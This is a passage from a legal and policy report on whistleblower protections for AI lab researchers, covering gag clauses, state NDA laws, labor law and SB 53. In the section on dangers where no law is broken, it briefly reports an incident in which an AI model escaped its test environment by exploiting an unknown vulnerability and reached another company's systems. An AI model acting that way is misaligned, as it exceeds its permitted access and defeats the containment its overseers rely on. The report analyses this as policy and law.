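The phrase comes from the state's case law on wrongful dismissal, in which judges look for a public policy in constitutions, statutes, regulations and earlier decisions. A researcher would want to cite *Gardner v. Loomis Armored* (1996), in which a company fired an armored-truck driver who had broken its rules by leaving the truck to rescue a woman from a man with a knife. The Washington Supreme Court held that the dismissal violated a clear public policy in favor of saving people from life-threatening danger.

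Could releasing a gravely dangerous model violate the same policy? It's an attractive idea, but there are four difficulties:

- *Gardner* concerned an immediate threat to one person and an employee's attempt at rescue. A researcher would be asking a court to find that the company's own lawful conduct violated public policy because of a disputed forecast.
- The conduct has to be "recognized" as contrary to public policy. A worker's reasonable belief is enough for the listed offenses but apparently not for this one, so a researcher who guessed wrong about the policy would have no protection.
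- The conduct must occur at the workplace, at a work event, between employees, or between employer and employee. Training a model in the office might qualify, though releasing it to customers is a less natural fit.
- Employers may still protect confidential information "that does not involve illegal acts". The exception does not mention public policy, so a lab could apparently keep a test result secret where the danger it reveals is lawful.

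The ban on retaliation may be narrower than the ban on gag clauses. The public-policy phrase reads as a separate category in the part of the statute that voids clauses, but in the part that forbids dismissal it seems to describe the harassment, wage violations and other offenses already listed. A court might therefore void a gag clause about some other breach of public policy and still let the employer fire the person who spoke. The legislature did tell courts to interpret the law liberally, but no court appears to have applied it to a warning about a product. A researcher would be unwise to rely on it without consulting a lawyer.

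### Enforcement, and how employers have adapted

Workers do most of the enforcement, either by suing or by defending themselves when an employer sues. No state agency appears to have fined companies for the wording of their contracts as systematically as the SEC has.

Washington gives workers the strongest reason to sue. An employer there breaks the law by asking a worker to agree to a forbidden clause or by threatening to enforce one. Each worker can claim $10,000 or their actual losses, whichever is more, plus legal fees, without showing that the clause silenced anyone. Illinois awards damages and fees only after the worker wins a decision that the employer can no longer appeal.

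A lawsuit against the e-cigarette maker Juul shows how a broad clause can survive in court. Juul's NDA covered any information whose disclosure "could be detrimental to the interests of the Company" and put the burden on employees to prove that something was not confidential. Marcie Hamilton, a former director of program management, lost a bonus and the first block of equity for refusing to sign Juul's severance agreement. Hamilton sued in 2020 under a California law that lets workers seek penalties on the state's behalf, and the case eventually covered more than 3,000 employees.

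In *Hamilton v. Juul Labs, Inc.*, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed four of the six original claims but allowed the plaintiff to amend them. California courts prefer to interpret a contract so that it is lawful, and the judge thought the NDA could be read as covering only proprietary information. The two surviving claims rested on section 12964.5 and a rule against making employees sign terms that the employer knows are illegal.

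This way of reading contracts favours the employer that wrote them. An employee who sees a ban on saying anything harmful keeps quiet, even though a judge may later rule that the clause was never that broad. The SEC takes nearly the opposite approach and penalises companies for wording that might discourage disclosure. SB 331 moved California some way towards the SEC's position by requiring the protective sentence. A judge can interpret a vague clause charitably, but it is harder to read a missing sentence into a contract.

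Employers have adapted mostly by adding sentences to their gag clauses that protect talk of unlawful acts. Drafters of new contracts tend to copy these sentences from the statute and leave the rest of the clause in place. When Illinois amended its law, Schilling, Feczko and Orozco of Littler, a law firm that represents employers, summarised the change as a duty to remove language that might restrict reports of unlawful conduct. The amendment applies to contracts that employers make, modify or extend from January 2026, so older contracts can stay in use until employers modify or extend them.

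California employers can also still buy an employee's silence by settling before anyone files a claim in court or with an agency. The state's ban on secret settlements applies only after such a filing, and Section 12964.5 exempts negotiated settlements of civil rights claims, including those the employee has raised only through the company's internal process.

A researcher who leaves an AI lab after a dispute purely about safety falls outside this exemption, so the exit agreement can't bar them from disclosing unlawful acts. But if the researcher has also filed a discrimination complaint and the lab settles everything together, the exemption may apply, and the lab could try to require silence about the safety dispute too.

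Whether people speak more freely under these laws is a separate question. deHaan and colleagues found that working conditions improved in states that passed the laws, while Chen and colleagues found that start-ups in those states hired about 8% fewer women.

### The three disclosures under NDA-narrowing laws

Illinois has the clearest rule for Case 1, where the researcher tells an agency about a misleading risk report. No contract there may restrict someone from reporting alleged "unlawful conduct" to federal, state or local officials, and the provision doesn't require the conduct to happen in the workplace. A lab could answer that the Act's stated purpose is to enforce employment law, but the text expressly includes crimes in general. In California the researcher would rely on section 12964.5, and so on the unsettled meaning of "in the workplace". If the argument from SB 53 is right, the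 same section would cover the researcher who took the Case 1 evidence to the press. The Speak Out Act and the New York and New Jersey laws don't apply.

Case 2 involves no unlawful act, so neither California's law nor Illinois's rule on reports to officials covers it. Only Washington's public-policy clause might apply, and its exception for confidential information would probably still let the lab protect the internal results.

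In Case 3, the researcher's non-disparagement clause lacks the required sentence making an exception for unlawful acts. California's Civil Rights Department gives an almost identical clause as an example of one that is unlawful and unenforceable in a separation agreement. If a court threw out the whole clause because the sentence is missing, only the NDA could still stop the researcher from warning the public about a danger that breaks no law. A court might instead refuse to enforce the clause only where it hides unlawful acts, and no court appears to have decided which approach applies. Any lab can remove this uncertainty for employees who leave in the future by adding the sentence, which would probably make the ban on criticizing lawful conduct enforceable.

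## What changed after states narrowed NDAs

Researchers can't count the warnings that gag clauses suppress, so they have compared what workers wrote in online reviews, reported to regulators and told journalists before and after states passed laws narrowing NDAs. By most measures, workers said more after the laws passed. The evidence on safety complaints is the most relevant to AI labs, but it is less settled than the evidence on reviews.

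### How researchers isolate the effect of a law

A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading. Most of the laws followed the #MeToo movement and came shortly before the Covid-19 pandemic, and both changed what workers complained about across the country. Most of the studies therefore use a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in places without the law from the change in places with it. In this invented example, the figures are safety complaints:

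| | Year before the law | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that narrowed NDAs | 100 | 130 | +30 |
| State that did not | 80 | 90 | +10 |

Complaints rose by 30 in the first state, but they would probably have risen by about 10 anyway, so a researcher would attribute about 20 to the law. This assumes that, without the law, complaints would have risen by the same amount in both states. Researchers can't observe that directly, but they can check whether complaints in the two states rose and fell together in earlier years.

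States often pass several rules at once. Suppose the first state also introduced harassment training, which also led to some complaints. A third comparison, between industries, can help separate the two effects. If the state's extra rise was 20 in industries where NDAs are common but 5 where they are rare, about 15 is due to the NDA law, as long as the training had the same effect in both groups. Economists call this a triple-difference design.

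### Harsher reviews from people who hid less

In *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022) applied the triple comparison to about 3.7 million reviews on Glassdoor, a website where workers rate their employers. They studied laws in California, New Jersey and Illinois that took effect in 2019 and 2020. They separated industries using survey data on NDAs. In that data, NDAs covered 41% of workers in construction and 70% in professional and technical services.

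Sockin and colleagues published the final version in PNAS in 2026. The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) reports that average ratings fell by about 6%, or roughly a fifth of a star. The "Cons" section of reviews grew about 8% longer, while the "Pros" section did not change. Mentions of harassment rose 24%, but only about 2% of reviews mention it, so the increase is fewer than one extra review in 200.

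Reviewers also became less likely to hide identifying details. In the 2022 draft, people who gave three stars or fewer became 23% less likely to hide their job title, and the drop was larger in reviews that mentioned harassment. This helps rule out the possibility that workplaces just got worse after the laws passed, because worse treatment would explain angrier reviews but would not give reviewers a reason to reveal more about themselves.

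The result rests on only three states, and in New Jersey, which had the narrowest law, the effect on ratings was not statistically significant, so it could easily be chance. Sockin and colleagues also ran 500 trials that treated randomly chosen states as if they had passed the laws, and about 5% of the trials produced a bigger fall in ratings than the real one. They found that news coverage of NDAs, which peaked around the time the laws passed, accounted for 20–30% of the effect, so a law that nobody hears about would probably do less. In *Breaking The Silence*, Gough interviewed one business owner who had never heard of New Jersey's law.

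Ratings fell for career opportunities and senior management as well as overall. Poor career prospects are legal, though, and these laws protect only disclosures about unlawful conduct. Perhaps workers thought the laws were broader than they are, or employers dropped whole clauses instead of narrowing them. Either explanation is mildly encouraging for Case 2, in which the researcher reports a danger that breaks no law. But a worker who speaks out because they misunderstand the law can still lose in court.

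### Reports to safety inspectors

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, carries out some inspections in response to worker complaints. These complaints are much more like Cases 1 and 2 than online reviews are, because an insider is telling a public authority about a danger.

*Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety* (Cheng, Li and Yang, 2025) compares facilities in states that narrowed NDAs with facilities elsewhere. After the laws passed, inspections prompted by whistleblowers rose significantly, and so did reported violations. The effect was larger in industries that use NDAs heavily, as expected if NDAs had been deterring complaints. It was also larger in firms whose employees worked longer hours.

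The size of the increase is less certain than its direction. Sockin and colleagues estimated in a draft that complaint-driven inspections rose 43% in an industry with average NDA use, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. The increase also appeared about a year late, after Covid-19 had given workers new hazards to report. The same draft reports a 26% rise in sexual harassment charges filed with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles job discrimination. Charges from men rose 33%. The 16% rise among women was not statistically significant, partly because women's charges had already gone up the year before.

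Since 1970, federal law has protected workers who complain to OSHA, so an employer could not lawfully have used an NDA to punish them. If Cheng and colleagues are right, broad NDAs had been deterring reports that workers were already entitled to make. The experiments on leases and noncompetes support the same conclusion, but this evidence is more direct because it concerns people reporting a danger.

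### Whether workplaces became safer

Cheng and colleagues found that after whistleblowers prompted an inspection, injuries fell at facilities in the affected states but rose at the same companies' facilities in states without the laws. This may be because managers moved risky work or safety funding from one site to another.

This complicates the more optimistic findings of deHaan and colleagues, who studied laws in thirteen states. They compared each company's locations in those states with its locations elsewhere, and found that injuries and safety violations fell where the laws applied. But if a company's injuries fell from 100 to 95 in states with the law and rose from 100 to 105 in the others, the comparison would show an improvement of 10, although the company as a whole would be no safer. They also counted total injuries, not injuries per hour worked, and total hours fell too.

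Violations rose in one study and fell in the other. Both findings may be right, since the studies use different data and extra inspections can uncover more violations even while conditions improve. The laws also vary a good deal. Stanford Law School's *Secret Settlement Reform* (2026) groups Arizona's law, one of the thirteen, with those that void an NDA only if the government is a party to it. Such a law should make little difference to the listed companies in deHaan and colleagues' main sample.

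The researchers had better evidence on hiring, from about 50 million job postings. Vacancies took an average of 38.5 days to fill, and employers filled them 2.1% faster after the laws passed, a difference of less than a day. The figure was 3.3% when the researchers compared counties on either side of a state border, and the main result held when they left out 2020, the first year of the pandemic. They argue that job seekers accept offers more readily when they can find out what a workplace is like. So employers may benefit slightly from these laws.

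More public complaints don't always lead to safer workplaces. deHaan and colleagues cite a study by Koenraadt, Raghunandan and Ruchti, who found that safety complaints on Glassdoor were followed by fewer OSHA inspections prompted by whistleblowers, and that employers did not improve safety measures. Some workers may post a complaint online instead of sending it to someone who can act on it.

### More employees in the news

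*Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) compares the number of press articles from 2018 to 2021 about listed companies headquartered in California, New Jersey or Illinois with the number about listed companies based elsewhere. Coverage of companies in those three states increased after the states' NDA limits took effect, mainly in articles about legal issues, crime and corporate social responsibility. Negative articles became more common, while the number of positive ones did not detectably change.

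Holstead and colleagues also searched the articles for signs that a journalist had talked to an employee or an anonymous source. These signs became more common in articles about companies in the three states, especially in stories about legal issues. Share prices reacted more strongly to negative articles than before, which suggests that investors learned something new from them.

The study has only one year of data from before California's law, which is a short period for checking whether coverage of the two groups had been moving together. It also sorts companies by headquarters, although many of their employees work in other states. And journalists may have looked harder for sources in places where NDAs were in the news. But employees still had to agree to talk, and the rise in employee sources is hard to explain if the laws had no effect on their willingness to do so.

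### The costs to women and to people who settle

Chen and colleagues found the 8% fall in the hiring of women by studying more than 50,000 venture-backed start-ups. The fall was concentrated among junior women and in small or male-dominated firms. The researchers think founders saw a greater risk of public harassment claims and reduced it by hiring fewer of the people most likely to make one. Start-ups affected by the laws also promoted more women to management, and more of their male managers left.

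Publicity about harassment may instead have made women less willing to join start-ups. Chen and colleagues can't exclude this, but Google searches for "MeToo" did not predict how many women firms hired. The start-ups also raised less venture capital after the laws, so slower growth could explain some of the fall. However, their hiring of women outside their home state did not change, which suggests that the state law was responsible.

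This is a serious drawback, and legislators who want to narrow NDAs over harassment should weigh it against the benefits of disclosure. It applies less directly to a law about AI safety warnings, because women are no more likely than men to learn of a dangerous test result. The equivalent risk is labs avoiding researchers who seem likely to speak out when they hire.

California's SB 820 (the STAND Act) has also mostly not caused the problems its critics predicted. They expected its ban on secret settlements to clog the courts or leave victims without offers. A team led by David Freeman Engstrom, Nora Freeman Engstrom and Jonah Gelbach examined more than 250,000 case filings in Los Angeles County. According to Stanford Law School, filings fell modestly and slightly more cases lasted over 18 months. The team also interviewed nearly two dozen practitioners. Only one thought the ban had weakened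 victims' bargaining position, and that lawyer thought it had done so in about 10% of cases.

That makes the worry about smaller settlements less convincing, although the only evidence on amounts is lawyers' impressions. The modest fall in filings would also be expected if employers had started settling more disputes before anyone filed a claim, when the ban does not yet apply.

### The clause or the protection from retaliation

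The three laws that Sockin and colleagues studied narrowed NDAs and also strengthened workers' protection from retaliation. A legislature that wanted to copy only one of these changes would need to know which one had the effect.

The triple comparison offers a partial answer. Reviews became more negative in industries where NDAs were common. A ban on retaliation protects workers whether or not they have signed an NDA, so if it were the whole explanation, reviews should have changed about as much in construction as in finance. But industries where NDAs were common also pay more, and well-paid workers have more to lose from being fired, so protection from retaliation may have mattered more to them. If so, it would be a mistake to attribute that difference to the NDAs.

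The fall in ratings was a little larger among current employees than former ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Because a company cannot fire someone who has already left, this suggests that fear of dismissal was not the only thing keeping people quiet. The evidence isn't conclusive, since former employees may still worry about references.

The other studies are less able to separate the effect of narrowing NDAs from the effect of protecting people against retaliation, because their main results compare states and so capture everything a state changed at the same time. Cheng and colleagues found a larger effect in industries that use NDAs heavily, which is some evidence that the clauses themselves mattered. None of this research covers a state that narrowed NDAs without adding protection from retaliation, so the safest reading is that the two changes together led people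 to speak more.

### How far the results carry over to AI labs

In some ways AI labs resemble the workplaces where these laws had the most effect. NDAs are very common in technical jobs, and Sockin and colleagues found that ratings fell in California when they analyzed it alone. Most of the leading American labs are based there. A lab researcher who stays silent because of an unenforceable clause makes much the same mistake as a factory worker who thinks an NDA forbids calling OSHA.

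A credible warning about an AI model is much easier to trace to its author than a Glassdoor review of a bullying manager, because the warning usually shows what the author worked on. Holstead and colleagues found that companies with large workforces drove the increase in news, probably because leaks are harder to trace when an employer has many staff. Sockin and colleagues' estimates were slightly larger at small firms, which is evidence against that explanation, but the difference could be due to chance. Even at a lab with thousands of employees, perhaps only a dozen people have seen a particular test result.

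Lab employees may also have far more money at stake than the typical reviewer, especially if they hold equity, so the same change in the law might lead fewer of them to speak.

Trade secrets are a further obstacle, since the state laws all let employers keep protecting them. That exception made little difference to most of the disclosures in these studies, because a worker can report harassment or a blocked fire exit without explaining how the company's product works. But the result of a safety test may reveal what a model can do and how the lab measures it, and the lab can call both trade secrets. Holstead and colleagues found no change in news about earnings, revenue and other financial matters, which the laws had left under NDAs. This gives reason to doubt that a law about misconduct would lead workers to disclose more technical results.

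The broad wording of NDAs makes this worse. Holstead and colleagues cite research by Hrdy and Seaman on employment contracts that had surfaced in trade secret lawsuits. Of these, 97% covered everything the employer considered confidential, and 40% made no exceptions, even for information already public.

OSHA also has inspectors who visit a site because a worker has complained and who can compare what they find with written standards. No American agency does this for dangerous AI models. The fall in injuries that Cheng and colleagues found came after inspections, so complaints alone might not have achieved it. Publicity about enforcement also seems to encourage reports. deHaan and colleagues cite work by Heese and Leonelli, who found that regulators' press releases led to more tips from workers at similar facilities. Without inspections of AI labs to publicise, a regulator couldn't encourage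 lab employees in this way.

Researchers could measure these laws' effects because bad reviews, injuries and harassment charges are common. Warnings of catastrophic risk are rare, and there are only a few frontier labs, most of them in one state. Even if a new law doubled the number of warnings, a study of this kind would probably not detect the increase.

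## Employees who speak together: what US labor law protects

Unlike the SEC's rule and most of the state laws, the National Labor Relations Act, the 1935 federal law on unions and collective action, can protect people who don't suspect anyone of breaking the law. Workers may complain together, even in public, about something legal, such as low pay. But the complaint has to concern their own jobs, which is a serious obstacle for safety researchers worried about harm to other people.

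### What section 7 covers

Section 7 of the Act gives employees the right to form unions, to bargain collectively and to engage in "other concerted activities" for their "mutual aid or protection". Employees engage in concerted activity when they act together, or on behalf of others, over working conditions. Under section 8(a)(1), an employer may not "interfere with, restrain, or coerce" employees who use these rights.

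Employees don't need a union for the Act to protect them. Open Casebook's *Self-Organization and Protected Concerted Activity* reproduces *Washington Aluminum*, a 1962 case in which the Supreme Court held that the Act protected non-union workers whose company fired them after they walked out of a freezing machine shop. Working conditions include pay, bonuses, safety and harassment, according to the law firm Thompson Coburn (2026). Pillsbury says employees may generally discuss these conditions with the public as well as with each other, so the Act can protect a letter to a newspaper.

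The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) enforces the Act. Its general counsel acts as prosecutor, and its members decide the cases. A worker has six months to file a charge. The Board can order an employer to withdraw a clause or to reinstate someone with back pay, but unlike the SEC, it can't impose fines. The NLRB's *Protected Concerted Activity* describes an employee at a vegetable packing plant who was fired after raising safety concerns with managers and a government agency on behalf of other workers. The case settled, and the employee got the job back with full back pay.

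### McLaren Macomb

In June 2020 McLaren Macomb, a Michigan hospital, told eleven surgery center greeters that their pandemic furlough had become permanent. It offered severance pay to those who agreed to keep the terms secret from almost everyone except spouses and professional advisers. The agreement also barred them from ever making statements to the hospital's employees or the public that "could disparage or harm the image" of the hospital (*NLRB v. McLaren Macomb*, 6th Cir. 2024). Anyone who broke these promises would owe damages and legal fees.

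An administrative law judge found that the hospital had acted unlawfully by bypassing the employees' union, but allowed the gag clauses. Under two Board decisions from 2020, *Baylor* and *IGT*, an employer could offer such clauses unless the circumstances made the offer coercive. The judge reasoned that these agreements were voluntary, went only to departing employees, and did not affect benefits they had already earned.

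In February 2023 the Board overruled both decisions and held that the wording of a severance offer can by itself violate the Act. A worker who must give up legal rights to get the money is under pressure to do so. Manatt's *NLRB* quotes the Board's warning that a contrary rule would give employers "an incentive" to offer unlawful terms. It doesn't matter whether the employee signs, and the Board, like the SEC, doesn't need to find that the clause silenced anyone.

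The Board was partly concerned about current employees, because a secrecy clause like OpenAI's keeps former employees from warning them about the terms.

Board member Marvin Kaplan dissented in part. He agreed that this hospital had broken the law, because it made the offer while unlawfully bypassing the union. But he argued that the Board had never before found a violation merely because an otherwise law-abiding employer offered language that might be read as limiting section 7 rights. That is a fair objection to punishing vague wording, though it is less convincing for a clause like the hospital's, which expressly restricted what people could tell its current employees.

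On appeal in September 2024, the Sixth Circuit enforced the Board's order because the offer was unlawful even under the 2020 decisions. It declined to rule on whether the Board was right to overrule those decisions. It also noted that courts no longer defer to the Board's interpretation of the Act, so the Board's rule may be harder to defend in a case that depends on it.

### Where the rule stands in late 2026

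A month after the Board's decision, its general counsel, Jennifer Abruzzo, issued a memo on the rule's scope. Gibson Dunn (2023) reports that Abruzzo thought the rule applied retroactively, to agreements people had already signed. Her successor, William Cowen, withdrew the memo on February 14, 2025. The withdrawal showed that gag clauses were no longer a priority for the agency's prosecutors, but it did not change the law, because such memos don't bind the Board (Venable, *Will the NLRB Revisit McLaren Macomb?*, 2026).

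The Board had too few members to decide cases for most of 2025. It regained a quorum in January 2026, and in April it unanimously applied *McLaren* to Prime Communications, a telecom retailer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *NLRB Reaffirms Limits on Severance Agreements* (2026) describes a ban on contacting other employees and a non-disparagement clause that the company expressly meant to be "as broad as possible". The two Republican members said they would be open to reconsidering *McLaren* in a later case. They followed it in this one because the Board traditionally requires three votes to overturn a precedent, according to Franczek's *NLRB Maintains McLaren Severance Agreement Standard for Now*.

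A third Republican, James Macy, joined the Board on August 17. Nine days later, *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* (Carey, 2026) listed the precedents that the current general counsel wants the Board to drop. Carey has already asked the Board to overrule *McLaren* in *Valley Radiology*, but told regional offices to keep applying existing law in the meantime. The new majority's first reversal, in September, instead ended some leeway for workers who lose their temper during protected activity, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. *McLaren* therefore appears to still be in force in December 2026, though probably not for long.

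If the Board returns to the more lenient test in its 2020 decisions, Anthropic's former severance terms, which offered extra money for a promise of silence, would probably be lawful again. OpenAI's exit papers might still be unlawful because they put vested equity at risk. The judge in the hospital case had approved the hospital's clauses partly because they didn't affect benefits employees had already earned.

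While *McLaren* remains good law, a general carve-out may not make a broad gag clause lawful. Buchalter's *Detrex Corp* (2026) describes a judge's decision that a generic sentence preserving section 7 rights did not cure the gag clauses in a severance agreement. A worker who reads a specific ban on criticism can't be expected to know what section 7 permits.

The Board applies a separate test, from *Stericycle* (2023), to rules that bind current staff. It considers whether an employee could reasonably read the rule as restricting section 7 rights, and then whether the employer has a legitimate need that a narrower rule would not meet. Carey wants to overturn this decision too. In February 2026, Carey had already encouraged regional offices to police workplace rules less aggressively, according to Proskauer's *No Harm, No Foul*.

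### Would a joint letter on catastrophic risk be protected?

Suppose twelve researchers at an American lab publish a letter about the dangers of its next model, and the lab fires them. The National Labor Relations Act protects them only if the letter meets four conditions.

**Are the signers employees and not supervisors?** The Act excludes independent contractors, managers who set company policy, and people who use their own judgment to hire, discipline or direct others. Coverage depends more on people's duties than on their titles. A scientist who runs experiments is probably covered, but one who leads a team and assigns its work may not be. The lab might therefore be free to fire the most senior signers, who may also be the best informed. The Act also doesn't cover the Google DeepMind staff in London who are protesting about their contracts.

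Twelve employees who sign a letter together are engaged in concerted activity. One person can sometimes qualify by speaking for colleagues or trying to organise them. In the NLRB's *American Federation for Children* (2023), an employee had asked co-workers to support the rehiring of a former colleague who was waiting for work authorization, and the Board held that the National Labor Relations Act protected this. But a researcher who writes a warning alone, without telling any colleague, is not engaged in concerted activity, even if the warning could save many lives.

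**The subject must concern the employees' own working conditions.** Most letters about catastrophic risk would fail this test. The workers in *Washington Aluminum* were objecting to the cold in their own workplace. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), by contrast, nursing-home employees called a state hotline about excessive heat, and the Board held that the Act did not protect them because they were acting for the residents.

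The closest recent case is the NLRB's *Korean Resource Center, Inc* (2026). Sangho Hwang, communications manager at a Los Angeles nonprofit, thought the design for a mural on its office building was offensive and complained by email to the activist in charge of the project. The nonprofit fired Hwang three days later. The Board's prosecutors argued that Hwang was trying to protect co-workers from racist imagery, and employees would have passed the mural on their way to work. Nobody disputed by then that the email was concerted, but the Board ruled unanimously that it was not for mutual aid or protection.

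Researchers could reply, correctly, that a catastrophe would kill them too, but their jobs would not expose them to more danger than their neighbors face. If the Board accepted their argument, almost any political cause could count as a working condition. The argument would be much stronger if the danger were inside the lab, for example if staff had to test a model's biology advice with real pathogens.

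A letter with more than one aim may still be protected. Mondaq's *When Protesting Is Not Protected* quotes a rule from the Board's 2024 *Home Depot* decision that concerted action is protected "so long as an objective is protected", even if other objectives predominate. That case concerned a worker who wrote "BLM" on a work apron after complaints about racism at the store. An appeals court sided with Home Depot in 2025, but according to the NLRB (2025), it relied on special circumstances, including the store's closeness to the site of George Floyd's murder. Lab employees can therefore still argue that mixed aims don't cost a letter its protection, at least until the new majority considers the question.

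**Is the statement so disloyal that it loses protection?** In *Jefferson Standard* (1953), the Supreme Court held that a television station could fire technicians who, during a contract dispute, handed out leaflets attacking the quality of its programs without mentioning the dispute. Employees who appeal to outsiders therefore risk losing protection if they don't say what their dispute with the employer is, and they lose it if they lie maliciously or attack the employer's product recklessly.

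Mentioning a labor dispute doesn't always protect employees who criticize their employer's product. Workers at a Jimmy John's sandwich franchise wanted paid sick leave and put up posters suggesting that sick employees might be making customers' food. The Board sided with them, but in *MikLin v. NLRB* (2017) a federal appeals court held that the posters were too disloyal. The court doesn't cover California, and judges there might disagree. The case is still worrying for AI researchers, because the posters linked a real working condition to a public danger, as a careful letter from lab employees would. Saying that a model threatens thousands of lives also disparages a product far more than saying that it might spread a cold.

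### A letter about gag clauses and a letter about danger

Compare two invented letters from the same twelve researchers:

> The company makes departing staff choose between their equity and their right to criticise the company. We ask it to delete that clause from every contract.

> The company's next model could help someone kill thousands of people. We ask it to stop training.

The Act very probably protects the first letter, which concerns the signers' pay and the terms on which they can leave, and which states the dispute openly without attacking the product. The second letter is about something more important, but it fails the working-conditions test and may fail the disloyalty test. The Right to Warn letter made both kinds of demand.

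The researchers could write a letter that does the same. They might say that the safety team has too few people to finish its tests before the release date, and that managers press them to approve results they don't trust. Workload and the threat of discipline are working conditions, and under *Home Depot* it would not matter that the signers cared more about the model. The complaint about working conditions would have to be genuine, and the letter would have to connect the danger to it.

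In 2022 SpaceX employees wrote an open letter protesting Elon Musk's "sexually charged comments on Twitter", and the company fired several of them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk’s SpaceX illegally fired workers who criticized him, NLRB alleges* (2024), an NLRB regional director issued a complaint over eight dismissals, which suggests that prosecutors think the law can protect a letter whose subject extends beyond the workplace. A complaint is only an allegation, and the Board does not appear to have ruled on the letter. Staff can also more easily connect a chief executive's remarks about sex to their treatment at work than they can connect a model's ability to help with a weapon.

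The signers could write that they had no time to finish the tests, but even a protected letter probably could not safely include the results. Employers may still guard trade secrets, and Axley's *Will the New NLRB Sever from Severance Agreement Precedents on Gag Clauses?* notes that Abruzzo's memo accepted narrow clauses against disclosing proprietary business information.

### The lone researcher

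In Cases 1 and 2, a single researcher tells an agency about a misleading report or a dangerous model. Neither disclosure is concerted or concerns the researcher's job. The NDA may still violate the Act, because it forbids telling anyone about the lab's "staff", which could cover their pay and how managers treat them. The lab could fix this by narrowing "staff" and leaving "test results" in place.

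Case 3 is more complicated because the clause and the warning have to be judged separately. Under *McLaren*, the lab probably broke the law by offering the non-disparagement clause, unless the researcher was a supervisor. If a charge is filed within six months, the Board could order the lab to withdraw the clause, which would incidentally help the researcher. The NDA would remain, and the lab could write a narrower non-disparagement clause that allowed former staff to discuss working conditions but banned other criticism.

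Section 7 does not protect the warning itself, because the researcher is speaking alone about a danger to the public. The Act could cover it only if the researcher spoke with or for colleagues about an issue in their jobs, such as pressure to approve the model. The researcher could then include the danger in the letter to explain why the pressure matters.

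## Reports of danger where no law has been broken

None of the laws described so far clearly protects the researcher in Case 2, who tells an agency that a lawful model is gravely dangerous. Most whistleblower protections for American private-sector workers apply only if the worker suspects a violation of law. Few laws restrict an AI model's capabilities, so a lab can build a very dangerous model without breaking the law.

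*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes an incident during a cybersecurity evaluation. An OpenAI model broke out of its test environment by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the escape and warned a government body.

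Requiring a violation gives judges a fairly clear test and leaves employers free to overrule staff who disagree with them about an acceptable risk. The requirement works reasonably well in industries such as aviation, where regulators have turned many of the known dangers into rules. In AI, it can protect an employee who reports a late filing but not one who reports that a model could help someone make a pathogen.

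Federal employees have had a broader right for decades. The Whistleblower Protection Act protects a government worker who reports a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if no law has been broken. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* that another law protects employees of federal contractors. That law also covers substantial and specific dangers, so a lab with a federal contract may already owe its staff some protection when they report a danger that breaks no law. But a court might require the danger to be connected to the contract, which would exclude much of a lab's research.

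### New York's Labor Law 740

New York gave private-sector workers a similar right on January 26, 2022. The law, as set out in the New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740*, bars employers from retaliating against an employee for disclosing a practice that the employee reasonably believes breaks a law or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety".

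In *Quirk v. Emergency Housing Group* (2003), the New York Appellate Division held that a claim under the older version required proof of an actual violation that also endangered the public. A worker who reported a lawful danger therefore had no claim, and neither did one who was reasonably mistaken about the law.

The new version has no minimum number of victims, but the requirement that a danger be "substantial and specific" still excludes some complaints. In *Katz v. Quality Building Services*, decided under the older version, which used the same phrase, New York's Appellate Division held that a company's failure to check applicants' immigration status was not such a danger. A general fear that AI will end badly would probably not be specific enough, but a test result showing that a particular model gives usable instructions for a nerve agent probably would be.

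Section 740 covers current and former employees, whatever their job duties, and individual contractors. They may report to a supervisor or to almost any public body, including courts, police, federal and state agencies, and members of Congress. They may also refuse to take part in the dangerous practice.

The main restriction is that an employee must normally try to tell a supervisor, and give the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem, before going to a public body. Exceptions apply if the danger is imminent and serious, if the employee reasonably expects a supervisor to destroy evidence, or if the employee reasonably believes the supervisor already knows and won't act. The last exception could often apply at a lab, where managers may have seen the test results first. But a researcher who skips this step to stay anonymous risks a court later deciding that no exception applied.

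Section 740 also does not directly restrict gag clauses. A New York lab can keep asking new staff to sign the NDA from the three cases. If the lab sued someone over a protected report, the lawsuit might count as retaliation, because the law forbids an employer to "penalize" an employee or former employee for using their rights. This is uncertain, because the examples in the law's definition of retaliation are about jobs and immigration status.

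New York has since passed a frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, which appears to contain no whistleblower protection. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes the act's transparency rules as substantially identical to those in California's SB 53. The omission matters less in New York than it would elsewhere, because section 740 already protects someone who reports a breach of any state law. Section 740 would help a researcher in a lab's New York office, but probably not a colleague in San Francisco.

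### How SB 53 limits contracts

California's SB 53 is narrower than New York's approach on who may speak and about what, but it deals with contracts directly. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) prohibits a frontier developer from acting to "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. The state's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, already banned rules and policies that stop employees from reporting violations. For covered employees, SB 53 extended that ban to contracts and to reports of dangers where no law has been broken.

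The law bans even entering into such a contract, so a lab can violate it before anyone tries to report anything. The NDA in the three cases forbids disclosing test results "to anyone", so a lab that asks a covered employee to sign it today probably violates SB 53. If the employee signed before the law took effect in January 2026, the law still bars the lab from enforcing the NDA against a protected report.

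An ordinary carve-out for violations of law would not solve the lab's problem, because it leaves out lawful dangers. An invented clause that would come closer to complying:

> Nothing in this Agreement prevents Employee from telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person at the Company about a serious danger to the public, whether or not it involves a violation of law.

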